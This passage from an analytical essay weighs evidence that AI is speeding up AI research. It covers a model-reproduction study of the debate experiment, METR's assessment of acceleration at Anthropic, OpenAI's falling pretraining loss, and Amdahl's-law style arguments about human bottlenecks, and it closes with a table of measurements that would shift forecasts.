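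Human selection limits the speed-up. A hundred times as many agents would produce a hundred times as many ideas, but the researcher would still need 10 hours for each success. To go faster, the lab would have to hire more good judges, build better screens or accept more failed experiments. Research could become much faster under this arrangement, but it would not be fully automated.

### Progress that pass-or-fail grades hide

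Models could be getting steadily better at research while their output remains useless. In August 2026, a researcher described giving 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each at reproducing an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. In the experiment, a small network has to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, which two players take turns revealing. One player argues for the true digit and the other for a false one.

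Graded pass or fail, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, and all three attempts by GPT-5.6 largely succeeded. But the researcher also listed 14 requirements for a correct version, and the number that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close, with errors as small as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents act as partners.

We should expect a sudden jump in the success rate when a task has many parts. A model that meets each of 14 requirements 80% of the time, independently, gets everything right in 4% of attempts. At 95% per requirement it succeeds in 49% of attempts, and at 99% in 87%. Similarly, the agents whose papers were rejected in the shadow evaluations could be far from adequate or a few improvements away.

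The early attempts were also so bad that a checker would have found little difference in quality between them, so the task might have looked impossible to verify. This suggests that how hard a task is to check can change as the attempts improve.

However, the study covers only one task, and the paper had been public for years. The researcher could write the 14 requirements because the right design was already known. An open question has no such list, and models are poor at writing their own criteria. The study shows that hidden progress is possible, but gives no reason to assume it is happening in open-ended research.

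### How much faster the labs are moving

Reports from inside the labs offer a more direct test than benchmarks, but their findings conflict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) accompanied a model that scored above Google DeepMind's usual trend, but the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and Google credited the high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

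In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Things may have changed since October. AI could also be contributing a great deal while the pace stays the same, if further improvements are getting harder to find.

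The evidence for a speed-up is stronger at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

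Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The estimate therefore shows that scored capabilities are improving faster, but it is weaker evidence about open-ended ones.

AI may not have caused the change, either. nostalgebraist's Shortform (2024), a running thread of comments, notes that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's rate doubled only once, in late 2025, so it could have gained the same benefit from reinforcement learning, only later.

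METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, and it bases its 80% guess partly on evidence it can't publish. The rival explanation fits the public scores well but can't be tested against the redacted data.

This uncertainty is not a reason to believe that forecasts predict progress too early. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that a doubling is several months ahead of AI 2027. If METR is right, some careful forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress, at least on scored capabilities.

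### The faster fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's data show a sharper change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports how well 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted unseen text before reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that their prediction error, or loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

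The ratio is large partly because loss had been falling so slowly before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became far more capable through later training. Loss falling seven times faster therefore doesn't mean that AI progress has sped up by the same factor.

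*gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, offers an explanation for the fast fall that doesn't involve AI doing research. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research all at once and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. The timing fits. A company can catch up like this only once, so the fast fall might not last.

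Capability indices don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. The loss data come from OpenAI's own code, so they measure prediction of familiar kinds of text, not the ability to choose a research direction.

### A doubling is compatible with a human bottleneck

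If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go twice as fast, and further improvements in AI's half would not speed it up any more. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit, known as Amdahl's law, as one possible future. In another, the "expanding pie", automation keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so research may go very fast without ever becoming fully automated.

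Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling implies much more than this. Models improve through both better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate and algorithms account for a share s of progress, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve (1 + s)/s times as fast, or 3 times as fast if s is a half.

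Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that computing power matters as much as labour. If computing power stays the same, labour then has to grow by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so a threefold speed-up requires nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times as much effective labour because ideas become harder to find.

If labour is ten times as productive, the work that only people can do, at their old speed, took up at most a tenth of their time before, so the sceptic's bottleneck would be much smaller. But the tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities. If its share is 90%, algorithms have to improve only 2.1 times as fast, which requires labour productivity to rise about 4.5-fold, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If labour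 also matters twice as much as experiments, a threefold rise is enough, and people could still be doing a third of the original work at their old speed.

Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold boost, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty estimating their own speed-up.

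Code output is no better as a measure. Kwa argued that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic staff merge each day implied at least a doubling of their productivity. One reader replied that their team now tests product ideas faster but finds good ones about as often as before. In the cost model, this happens when ideas and code become easier to produce but the judge stays the same.

Full automation requires more than any of these speed-ups, because AI must also do the last few tasks, and runaway progress requires even more. Davidson took METR's assessment as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power. A twofold speed-up shows that a shortage of experiments doesn't block all acceleration, but the shortage could still limit progress later.

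### Measurements that would change a forecast

Toner and colleagues warn that both camps can explain away most new evidence. Optimists expect each bottleneck to fall to better tools, and sceptics expect each success to be followed by a wall. Forecasters could avoid some of this by saying in advance which results would move their dates:

| Measurement | Result that favours an earlier date | Result that favours a later date |
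|---|---|---|
| Old and new models on the same unpublished research questions, graded blind | Grades rise as fast as time horizons | Grades barely move while benchmarks climb |
| Small experiments compared with full-size ones | Small gains usually carry over | Many gains disappear at scale |
| Success rate of full experiments chosen by agents and by people | Agents match people | Agents need many more experiments per success |
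| How researchers spend their time | Time spent selecting and checking falls | Time spent selecting and checking grows |
| Loss reached with a fixed amount of computing power | The fast fall continues through 2027 | The fall slows once the backlog of ideas runs out |

Labs already have much of this information. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how they distribute computing power and how their researchers divide their time. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing spending on human-designed experiments with spending on AI-designed ones.

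The rate at which a judge rejects good ideas is harder to measure, because nobody tests the ideas it rejects. If 1% of ideas are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones (t = 0.9) and 5% of the bad ones (f = 0.05), only about one rejected idea in 940 would have worked, so testing a random sample would take far too many experiments. A lab could instead hide its own unpublished successes among an agent's proposals and count how many the judge accepts.
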